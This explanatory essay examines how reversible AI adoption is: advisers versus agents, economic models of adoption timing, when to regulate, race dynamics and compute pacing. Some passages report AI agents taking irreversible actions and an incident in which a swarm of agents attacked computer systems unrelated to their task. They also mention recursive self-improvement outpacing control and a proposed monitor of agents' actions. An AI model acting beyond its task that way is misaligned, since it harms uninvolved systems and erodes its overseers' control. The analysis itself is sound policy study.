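An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running software or sending messages. A non-agentic system makes predictions or explains things and leaves the actions to people. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The researchers also suggested using the system as a safeguard that estimates whether an agent's planned action would cause harm.

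The owner of an AI adviser can often turn it into an agent later by adding software that carries out its suggestions. Switching off an agent won't bring back the files it deleted or undo the messages it sent. If a company has replaced its staff with agents, switching them off also stops the work the staff used to do.

That software is easy to add, which is also a weakness. A company that has promised to use AI only for advice can break the promise in an afternoon, and if the weights are open, anyone else can build the agent. The restriction therefore works only if someone keeps enforcing it.

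The performance lost by using an adviser is hard to measure. Mozilla gives the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 a "50% horizon" of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. An adviser has no comparable score because a person has to carry out its suggestions. The two systems should be compared by how much human time each requires.

Suppose an adviser reduces a 12-hour task to four hours of human work. With an agent, the person spends an hour checking the result and, if the agent has failed, does the task with the adviser. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person works three hours on average, one hour less than with the adviser alone. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the average falls to 1.4 hours and the difference grows to 2.6 hours. Choosing the adviser therefore means giving up more time as agents improve, even if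 the adviser gets no worse.

Mistakes can reverse the comparison. If the better agent has a 5 percent chance of making an unnoticed error that takes 50 hours to repair, its expected time rises by 2.5 hours to 3.9 hours, almost the same as the adviser's. The adviser may be the better choice for work where an error could do lasting damage, but probably not for routine work that people can easily check.

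These figures are invented, and the Scientist AI paper is a proposal that doesn't report the performance of a complete system. The evidence is somewhat better for another kind of narrowness, leaving dangerous knowledge out of a general model. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which researchers removed documents related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The resulting models did worse on tests of harmful capabilities, with little change on unrelated ones. A developer can add the missing material later, so the choice is reversible. But a strong general model might work out what the researchers removed, and someone with the weights could try to train it back in.

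### When withdrawal is possible but too costly

| Choice | What reversal would require | Main obstacle | Who pays for the more reversible choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Retrieving every copy | Technical | Developers and users | Strong on permanence, weak on the harm that restraint avoids |
| Use unreadable reasoning | Returning to a readable model or training a new one | Economic | Mainly developers | Some measurements for current designs |
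| Rebuild work around one system | Finding another supplier and retraining staff | Economic | Employers | One major shutdown and early evidence of skill loss |
| Rely on general agents | Stopping them and reassigning the work, though past actions remain | Economic and political | Users, through extra human work | Mostly proposals |

Withdrawing a model can also become harder to justify as more people use it. Anthropic objected to the June order partly because the model had been deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and it argued that a narrow flaw in the safeguards shouldn't justify a recall. If losing access costs each user a dollar a day, a three-week shutdown costs $42 million with two million users and $4.2 billion with 200 million. With the larger number of users, a government or developer will want much stronger evidence of danger before withdrawing the model, even though withdrawing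 it is technically no harder.

A developer that offers hosted access so that it can reverse a release should therefore decide, while the model still has few users, what would make it withdraw the model. Important customers can also arrange a substitute at that stage, which makes a later withdrawal less disruptive and easier to accept.

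## What do economic models say about adopting AI slowly or reversibly?

An AI system becomes harder to withdraw as more people depend on it, so a society that adopts it slowly can change course more easily. Slow adoption also delays the benefits. Economists who have modelled this tradeoff disagree about how fast to adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

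### Waiting for good news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which every sector can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and a sector using the technology then may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, and the number of sectors using it doesn't affect how fast they learn.

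If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should use it in any year when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (h − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of that output, and r is the discount rate. The damage after a disaster is h times the new technology's output. μ is the current estimate of the chance that the new technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The left side is what the sector gains this year, and the right side is the chance of getting stuck this year times the resulting loss.

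In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so a sector that adopts at once has a 0.5 percent chance of getting stuck in the first year. The discount rate is 4 percent, and output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology and 2.6 percent with the new one. If the damage would be three times the sector's output, a sector that got stuck would lose the equivalent of 193 years of today's output. A 0.5 percent chance of getting stuck is therefore an expected loss of almost a year's output. Since the new technology starts out no better than the old one, the sector should wait.

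After 20 years without a disaster, μ has dropped to about 8 percent, and the new technology has overtaken the old one. Sectors then begin to adopt it, but gradually, because they differ in how much damage they could suffer. Those with the least to lose adopt first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

Faster growth can slow this down. The table applies the formula to Acemoglu and Lensman's two growth rates, with damages spread evenly between one and five times output.

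| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Share of sectors using it in year 20 | 3% | 5% |
| Share of sectors using it in year 40 | 78% | 30% |
| All sectors use it | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier because it soon outperforms the old one. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the damage also grows by 3.8 percent a year. This growth nearly offsets a 4 percent discount rate, so damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today, and the loss from getting stuck rises from 193 to 1,050 years of output. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

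This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt more. The result also assumes that a stuck sector stays stuck forever. If it instead has a 5 percent chance each year of getting unstuck, the loss from getting stuck drops to 46 years of output for the slower technology and 53 for the faster one, so the difference almost disappears.

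A lower chance of getting stuck in the first place (η) also allows earlier adoption. If η were 10 percent instead of 50 percent, the slower technology should reach its first sectors in year 6 and all of them by about year 22, roughly two decades sooner. In this model, reversibility is valuable mainly because it lets people use the technology earlier.

### Why firms move too early

A firm deciding whether to adopt the technology counts only the damage it would suffer itself. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count the square root of the total damage, so a firm that would cause damage of four times its output acts as if the damage were twice its output. Under this assumption, 92 percent of sectors would be using the slower technology in year 30, when only 29 percent should be.

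The wrong sectors may also adopt AI first. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might adopt the technology before a business that could use it safely. Taxing every sector at the same rate can slow adoption but can't change the order. Setting a separate tax for each sector can change it, but the government has to know how much damage each would do. In the first year, the firm that counts damage as two when it is four should pay 71 percent of its output for using the slower technology and five times its output, effectively a ban, for using the faster one.

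Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule called a regulatory sandbox. Firms in sectors with low potential damage can choose whether to adopt AI, while those in other sectors must wait until a set date. The government still has to judge which sectors are dangerous, but it doesn't have to put a price on the potential damage in each.

### What if only use reveals the harm?

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning. In its model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and they are more likely to discover it when more of them use it.

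In a simple two-period example with no discounting, a technology produces benefits of 10 per period if everyone uses it. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case full use also does damage of 55 per period. If half the people use it, both the benefits and the damage halve. Full use is therefore worth −1 per period on average, so nobody should adopt the technology if there is no prospect of learning more about whether it is harmful.

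In the first two rows of the table, everyone knows by the second period whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody has used it. This is a simple version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. In the last two rows, which follow Gans, the chance of finding out that a harmful technology is harmful equals the share of people who use it in the first period.

| What brings the news | Can people stop using it? | Wait | Half adopt now | All adopt now |
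|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | **8** | 7.5 | 7 |
| Time | No | **8** | 3 | −2 |
| Use | Yes | 0 | 3 | **7** |
| Use | No | 0 | **0.75** | −2 |

If people will find out over time whether the technology is safe, even without using it, they should wait, because they have an 80 percent chance of learning that it is safe and then gaining 10. If they can find out only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth nothing. When they can stop using the technology, they should all adopt it at once. They lose 1 on average in the first period and then keep the technology only if it is safe.

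In the last row, a compromise, half the people adopt a technology they can't give up and lose 0.5 in the first period. There is a 10 percent chance that the harm comes to light and they are stuck with a loss of 22.5. Otherwise everyone adopts it in the second period, which contributes 3.5 to the average. The expected total is 0.75.

The example also shows what a reversible design is worth. If the news comes with time, people wait whether or not the design is reversible, so they should pay no premium for reversibility. If the news comes only through use, reversibility raises the best result from about 0.8 to 7, so they should pay a premium of up to about 6. With damage of 40 instead of 55, the technology looks worth adopting from the start, and reversibility is worth 2 if the news comes with time and 5.3 if it comes only through use.

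When people can't reverse their decision, learning from use thus favours partial adoption. With damage of 55, none of them would adopt without the chance to learn, but with it, it is best for about 44 percent to adopt. With damage of 40, they would all adopt if they couldn't learn, but it is better for only two-thirds to adopt when they can.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, says that work turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That description is fair for the third row but too strong for the fourth. In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) places AI closer to the fourth row. He expects its consequences to be difficult to reverse and recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

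### How much can a small trial reveal?

Each assumption fits some harms. Developers can test whether a model gives useful instructions for a weapon before releasing it, but they can't learn in a laboratory how ten years of AI tutoring will affect children. Gans points out that a laboratory test is most reliable when the process under study works the same way outside the laboratory, which it often doesn't when people change their behaviour in response to the technology.

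The best result in the fourth row is only 0.75, partly because finding the harm takes so many users. Suppose instead that a trial with a tenth of them always reveals it. The trial then loses 0.1 in the first period, plus an average of 0.9 if its participants can't stop, and yields the same 8 afterwards. The best result rises to 7, even though adoption is still irreversible. Most of this is the testing value described in an earlier section. Being able to stop would add only another 0.9, so a good trial can replace much of the benefit of a reversible design.

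*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models limited trials of AI systems. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator either allows a wider release or has the system withdrawn. The paper's real-world example is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

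A trial is less useful for detecting harms that appear only when many people use a system. A hundred people using an AI system to write political messages will not show what happens to an election when ten million do. A short trial also will not reveal a harm that takes years to build up.

Waiting doesn't guarantee learning either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development and values them by how much they reduce cumulative hazard, the risk of disaster added up over time. In its scenario, an early one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117 if developers do their usual share of safety research, and by 0.255 if they also move computing power from other research into safety. If they use all their computing power to serve customers, they learn at half the usual speed. A pause that starts more than 17 months into the scenario increases the hazard in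 all three cases, because the existing model is already dangerous and there is little future risk left for new knowledge to prevent.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models people who learn both as the technology advances and by waiting. Advancing is risky because they can't undo it, while waiting delays benefits they want sooner. The paper recommends a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn, which works reasonably well even if the regulators are mistaken about how firms learn.

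### Should research back the safer path?

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) comes closest to modeling a choice between AI development paths. Two technologies, A and B, each suit some industries better than others. Researchers choose which one to work on, and a success raises its quality by one step. Each technology has the same chance of being harmful, at most 50 percent, and people learn whether it is harmful only by using it. Gans focuses on cases where the harm outweighs the benefit of one quality step but not of two.

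Suppose a quality step adds 100 to the value of each unit of use and the harm, if there is any, subtracts 150. In the first period, researchers improve A but not B, and industry discovers that A is harmful. Using A now means a net loss of 50 per unit, so industry should stop using it. The natural response might be to put most of the researchers on B.

But another success on A would raise its benefits to 200, leaving 50 after subtracting the harm of 150. A first success on B would yield 100 minus the expected harm. If B has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, its expected net benefit is 70, so B should get most of the researchers. At 40 percent, that benefit falls to 40, and A should get most of them. The two paths are equally attractive when B's chance of being harmful is one-third.

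Gans calls this "doubling down" on the harmful technology, A. It makes sense when one more improvement would outweigh the harm and the alternative, B, is too likely to be harmful as well. Even then, some researchers should stay on B, because the first few people on a neglected path add the most to its chance of success. Without intervention, the market would put too many researchers on A, because they look at the average return on each path and ignore how joining it affects those already there.

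The conclusion depends on the harm staying at 150 as the technology improves, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm grows with the technology. If A does harm worth 150 percent of its benefits, doubling its benefits to 200 also doubles the harm to 300, and more research on A is pointless. Each assumption suits some AI harms. A chatbot that leaks private data from its training may do about as much harm however capable it becomes, but a system that helps criminals break into computers does more harm as it improves. More research on a harmful technology is therefore a poor response to the dangers that worry people most about advanced AI.

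Gans also assumes that researchers and firms can switch paths for free. If switching instead costs 20 per unit of use, most researchers should work on B only if its chance of being harmful is below 20 percent, rather than below one-third. Once industry has committed to A, switching costs strengthen the argument for staying with it. Before then, they are a reason to make B easier to adopt, though the paper doesn't calculate how much that would be worth. In his paper on the rate of adoption, Gans does recommend public funding for several AI designs even if one dominates the market, because regulators need something to switch to if the leader proves harmful.

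### Bans, taxes and liability

Suppose again that A is harmful and that B has been improved once, with a 20 percent chance that it is harmful too. Gans compares four policies:

- A ban on research into A is the worst. Industries that prefer A keep using the existing version, at a loss to society of 50 per unit.
- A ban on using A prevents that loss. It also ends research on A, because nobody could sell the result, so society gives up the chance of an improved version worth 50.
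- A tax of 150 on each unit of A stops people from using the existing version, but an improved one could pay the tax and still be worth using.
- Liability makes whoever profits from a technology pay for the harm after it happens. It works like the tax for A, and also makes the users of B consider that B might be harmful.

Liability does at least as well as the tax, which does at least as well as the ban on use. Liability can do better than the tax because Gans allows regulators to tax only proven harm. B is therefore not taxed, although its expected harm is 30 per unit, and too many industries choose it.

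Liability doesn't fully correct this, since a firm that earns 100 from B can't pay for harm of 150. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the firm expects to pay at most 20, while the expected harm is 30. If the harm were 10,000, the expected harm would be 2,000, but the firm would still expect to pay at most 20. Gans accepts that the case for bans is stronger if the harm exceeds the benefit of two quality steps.

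Guerreiro and colleagues also object that developers may be more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. A developer who thinks B has a 2 percent chance of being harmful expects to pay only 2, even if the regulator thinks the chance is 20 percent. The regulator can't correct for this without knowing what the developer believes. This is their main reason for preferring compulsory trials to taxes, and it seems a good one for AI, where even leading researchers disagree widely about the dangers.

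### Deploy, pilot or wait?

A company deciding when to install an AI system risks locking itself into one that soon becomes outdated, even if the system poses no danger to society. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for such a company. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses that the paper's subject could affect the firm's investments.

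The company can deploy the system now, run a pilot, or wait one period to see how much AI improves. The values of these choices are:

Deploy = A·k₀·m₀ − I + δ·A·(k₀ + d)·[m₀ + ρ(E[M] − m₀)]

Pilot = −p + δ·E[max(A·(k₀ + ℓ)·M − I, 0)]

Wait = δ·E[max(A·k₀·M − I, 0)]

Today's best AI has quality m₀, and the next period's best AI has an unknown quality M. E stands for the average over the possible values of M. The company's skill at using AI starts at k₀ and rises by d if it deploys or by ℓ if it runs a pilot. Deployment costs I and a pilot costs p. A is the economic importance of the task, and δ is the discount factor.

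The most important parameter is ρ, the share of future progress that an installed system captures without a new investment. At ρ = 1, the company can switch to each new model as it arrives, while at ρ = 0 it has built its software and procedures so tightly around one model that it gains nothing from later ones without reinvesting.

In Tewari's main example, A is 1, k₀ is 0.8, m₀ is 1, I is 2, δ is 0.95, d is 0.2, ℓ is 0.4 and p is 0.12. We can treat the sums of money as millions of dollars. If the average quality of AI next period is 1.8 and the installed system captures 20 percent of the improvement, deploying now costs $2 million, earns $800,000 immediately, and earns 0.95 × 1 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about $1.1 million, in the next period, for a net loss of $98,000.

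Waiting is worth only $14,000, because the company would then need a quality above 2.5 to profit from deployment. A pilot would give the company enough skill to profit from any quality above 1.67. The pilot is worth $117,000 after its cost, so it is the best choice.

If the system captured 80 percent of the improvement, deploying now would be worth $358,000, and the company should go ahead. The break-even share is about 48 percent.

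Tewari assumes that a high ρ costs nothing, but acknowledges that making a system easy to upgrade can add cost and complexity. In the same figures, raising ρ from 20 to 80 percent increases the value of deploying by $456,000, to $358,000. At 20 percent, however, the company would have chosen the pilot, which is worth $117,000. It should therefore pay no more than the difference, $241,000, for the higher ρ, or about 12 percent of the cost of deployment.

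A company that expects faster progress can have reason to commit later. If the average quality next period is 2.4 instead of 1.8, a system that captures 20 percent of the improvement is worth $16,000, while the pilot is worth $726,000. To justify deploying now, the system would have to capture about 73 percent of the improvement, up from 48 percent. Tewari's company delays because it could get stuck with a technology that falls behind. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster progress can justify delay, but their planner is concerned about getting stuck with a technology that does growing harm.

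The pilot does so well partly because Tewari assumes that it raises the company's skill by half and that all of this skill remains useful with the next generation of AI. If staff learn only the quirks of one model, ℓ is close to zero and the company gains almost nothing for its $120,000.

AI developers face a similar choice when they update their products. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models these updates as a sequence of cheap, reversible patches and rarer pivots that cost more and are harder to reverse.

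### Missing numbers and losses without a limit

None of these models uses measured values for its most important parameters. Acemoglu and Lensman got their initial 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they assumed the 50 percent chance that a sector would be unable to give up AI. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about such figures. Tewari describes his numbers as illustrative. Researchers could estimate some of these values, for example by recording how often companies manage to replace one AI model with another and what it costs. The chance that a whole sector will be unable to give up AI is much harder to estimate before anyone has tried.

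More fundamentally, all these models assume people survive the harm and can act on what they learn. In the third row of the two-period table, adopting at once is worth 7 more than waiting. If the first period of use also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss from which nobody recovers, waiting would be better if that loss exceeded 7,000, or 700 times the benefit of a period's use. Some people would consider human extinction a far greater loss than that, and others would object to putting a number on it.

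Economic models usually account for large losses by assuming some risk aversion, but their results then depend heavily on how much they assume. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates whether building transformative AI is worthwhile for various growth and discount rates. Building it is worthwhile in nearly every case for which the calculation gives an answer when the risk aversion coefficient is 0.7, but never when the coefficient is 2.

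## Should AI developers wait, or should regulators?

People who apply option reasoning to AI disagree about who should wait. Some think building a more powerful model is the irreversible step, so they want developers to understand their current models first. Others want legislators to wait until they know what needs regulating, because they see a new law as the step that can't be reversed.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues against early AI laws. A regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve, much as a company can build now or later. Acting now gives up some of that flexibility, so a rule has to be worth more than the chance to write a better one once the problems are clearer. Rinehart adds that American AI companies are already subject to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts,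 as well as more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents. Waiting leaves companies unsure what rules they will face, but Rinehart thinks badly written state laws would be worse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons to slow AI development now. The first is that AI systems are doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The second is that in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

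A government could follow both pieces of advice if developers slowed down by themselves. If they won't, it has to choose.

### Which is harder to undo?

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives some evidence that laws are hard to change. Only 27 bills passed by Congress in 2023 became law, so a mistake in a federal statute can last for years. It also describes SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the legislature would have had to pass another to cover such models.

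This shows that a law can go out of date quickly, but the outdated law would have been too weak rather than too strict. That is a better argument for letting an agency update the law's definitions than for having no law.

Other kinds of regulation are much easier to reverse. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers to report on their most advanced models, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The export order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. Rinehart's argument is therefore strong against a detailed statute but weak against a rule an agency can withdraw.

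Deployed technology varies just as much in how reversible it is. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights, and a new training method is hard to take back once rivals have copied it.

To compare the two with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a type of AI is dangerous, and everyone will know in two years whether it is. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a disaster. A law would prevent the disaster but cost $2 billion a year in lost innovation, and if the law proved unnecessary, it would still stay in force for ten years.

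Passing the law now costs $20 billion more than waiting if the AI is safe and $4 billion more if it is dangerous, or $16.8 billion more on average. Because waiting carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, the government should act now if the disaster would cost more than $840 billion. If the law expired automatically after two years, passing it now would cost only $4 billion more than waiting, and that threshold would fall to $200 billion.

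Slow legislatures are also a reason to act early. If Congress needs three more years to pass a law after learning of the danger, waiting leaves the country exposed for five years instead of two, and the threshold for passing the ten-year law drops from $840 billion to $360 billion. Legislative delay is also a drawback of expiry dates, since Congress may fail to renew a law that is still needed.

### Preparing to regulate

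Winter and Bullock propose a way to wait without being caught unprepared, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now but spend a great deal on being able to regulate well later. The spending is the premium, and a later decision to regulate would exercise the option. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years.
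2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

The fourth assumption separates this proposal from Rinehart's. If a government could hire experts and set up secure reporting within a month, it could wait without paying any premium. Rinehart thinks regulators already have robust tools. Winter and Bullock think a government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will finish too late, which was also the risk with the Thames Barrier.

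Their main recommendations are:

- **Information.** Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to the government. The reporting rule that the government dropped would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent auditors would come later.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law.
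- **Testing.** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, a firm legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much funding.
- **Staff.** Agencies would pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.
- **Security.** The government would set standards for protecting model weights, because it can't hold back a model that a foreign power has already stolen.
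- **Flexible rules.** Some rules would take effect only if a specified event occurred, and agencies could update key definitions.

Winter and Bullock also want Congress not to override state AI laws until it has decided on a federal replacement. A 2025 proposal would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress rarely passes laws, so a ban on regulation could be as hard to reverse as regulation.

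### Is almost unlimited spending justified?

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on these preparations. They say that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being wasted, the other 5 percent would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

For a programme that costs $1 billion, a thousandfold return means an expected benefit of $1 trillion. If the programme has only a 5 percent chance of working, it has to be worth $20 trillion when it does. If a good transition to transformative AI is worth $1,000 trillion more than a bad one, a successful programme would have to make a good transition two percentage points more likely to achieve that return, but only 0.002 points more likely to break even. The case for spending the first few billion is therefore strong even if Winter and Bullock greatly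 overestimate the return.

The case for spending without limit is much weaker, because later spending usually achieves less. Suppose the first billion dollars does return a thousand times its cost, but each further billion returns half as much as the one before. The tenth billion returns about twice its cost and the eleventh slightly less than its cost, so the government should stop at $10 billion. Hiring probably follows a similar pattern. Once an agency has recruited the few hundred people who understand the most advanced models, more money will mostly raise their salaries.

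The argument also requires the other 95 percent to be harmless. If a programme is equally likely to make the transition better or worse by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however much is at stake. If it is slightly more likely to make the transition worse, the enormous stakes become a reason to avoid it even if it is free. Winter and Bullock limit their claim to measures that seem likely to help, but that judgement then matters far more than the cost, and the 95 percent figure does not support it.

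Political capital is scarcer than money. Congress passes few laws by Winter and Bullock's own count, so a campaign for one bill can crowd out another. Supporters have to choose which bill to push first, and a test that almost every measure passes can't help them do that.

Doubts about whether a government would use its new abilities are less damaging. If it acted in time in only one case out of ten, a thousandfold return would still be hundredfold.

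### Would governments misuse the option?

Winter and Bullock reply to several objections, including that regulators equipped to intervene will start to see reasons to do so everywhere. Winter and Bullock can't rule this out, but they point out that most of their measures give regulators information and staff rather than power over companies, and they want elected officials to supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action.

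They also accept that agencies able to change rules quickly give the public less say. But they answer that an unprepared government is more likely to panic and take over AI development itself, which would be even less democratic. They reply to people who prefer private regulators that a public office would have to license those regulators, and that only a government can force a reckless company to comply.

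They take the danger of abuse most seriously, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list. In their view, the US government has already misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

These replies are convincing about reporting rules and testing, but less so about staff. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president. That makes it harder to build up expertise there, because a president can replace within a week people the agency took years to recruit.

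Another reader wrote that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Winter and Bullock recommend rules with a trigger but do not specify the trigger.

### What a rival does to the value of waiting

A developer that waits may lose its place to a competitor. The project in the earlier example costs 100 and will be worth either 160 or 60. Building now is worth 10, and waiting for the news is worth 30. If a rival has a 50 percent chance of taking the opportunity in the meantime, waiting is worth 15, which is still better than building now. If that chance is above two-thirds, building now is better, even though the news would be just as useful.

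An investor who rushes into this project can lose at most 40. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models a race in which a mistake can ruin everyone. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of it, and I is the leader's investment. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each country loses D.

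Suppose V is 10, I is 1 and D is 100, in trillions of dollars. Suppose also that π is 80 percent and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Leading is worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and following is worth −20. Each country would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed AGI.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is 20 no matter who deploys the system, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], which is 1.25 here. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], or 26.25. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, the first threshold would still be 1.25, but the second would rise to about 251.

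Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70 percent chance. Following would then cost it 30 instead of 20, so its advantage from leading rises from 7 to 17. Tan calls the extra 10 the saviour premium. The premium grows with D, so the country that worries most about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to rush.

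The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one country holds back, the other will certainly deploy a system that is no safer. If the other country instead deploys with probability q, the expected loss is 20q from holding back and 13 from deploying, so a country should hold back if q is below 65 percent. If D is 1,000, it should hold back unless q is above 96.5 percent. A larger catastrophe is therefore a reason for caution, as long as each country thinks the other might also hold back.

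Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race unless it changes the payoffs. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. After the Hugging Face incident, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down, but they had not agreed on a limit by early December, so they may only have changed what they say.

### What would restore the option?

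Tan's remedies change the payoffs or make it possible to check what a rival is doing. The first makes the leader pay for a catastrophe on top of its share of the damage. Tan's formula for the minimum payment gives zero when the winner takes everything, which contradicts the rest of the model. Solving the payoff equations gives a payment of 100, equal to D. In the example that is $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. No developer could pay that much, and the catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it.

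Sharing the prize also works, but the shares must be nearly equal. In the example, the suicide region disappears only if the follower gets almost 49 percent of the value. Promising to share a tenth of the profits would barely affect the race.

Verification lets each side see that the other isn't about to deploy, which in the example means that q is low. Tan expects verification to work well while both are far from AGI. When they are close, though, a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if the two sides make it early.

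Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a limit on computing power that companies could verify. Each company would disclose how it uses its computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and companies would then limit the share they spend on making models more capable. In an example disclosure, this share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, with most of the freed computing power going to customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably too little time to make AI safe, and that it should be used to set up a more durable agreement.

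Companies would have strong reasons to cheat on a slowdown. In the full version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic checks are not robust enough to verify one, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. The auditors also need to know what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies can relabel their research.

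Checking a foreign rival is harder. Some proposed treaties would monitor large data centres, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model without one. But Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this makes such treaties less reliable, because smaller, unmonitored data centres may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

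### What delay costs

If AI could cure major diseases, more people would die of them with every year of delay. Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks AI could cure most of them within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power as a warning. They think heavy regulation made it too expensive to replace dirtier energy, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result.

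*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most developed version of this argument. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He argues that everyone alive will die without it, so even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting. Import AI (2026) quotes him as replying "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" to those who think superintelligence would kill everyone.

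Suppose, for illustration, that people have an average of 40 years left to live, but would live another 1,000 if superintelligence arrived safely. If they had to choose between developing it now and never developing it, they should accept any risk of catastrophe below 96 percent.

But they can also wait. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and 0.8 percent of people die each year, roughly the current world rate. A year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a little more than half a percentage point. People should therefore wait if a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20 to 18 percent, and go ahead once another year would cut it by only a tenth of a point.

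Bostrom similarly concludes that, in many of his models, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Tan expects rivals to be most tempted to rush at that stage, so a pause then may be the hardest to keep, even though it would teach developers the most.

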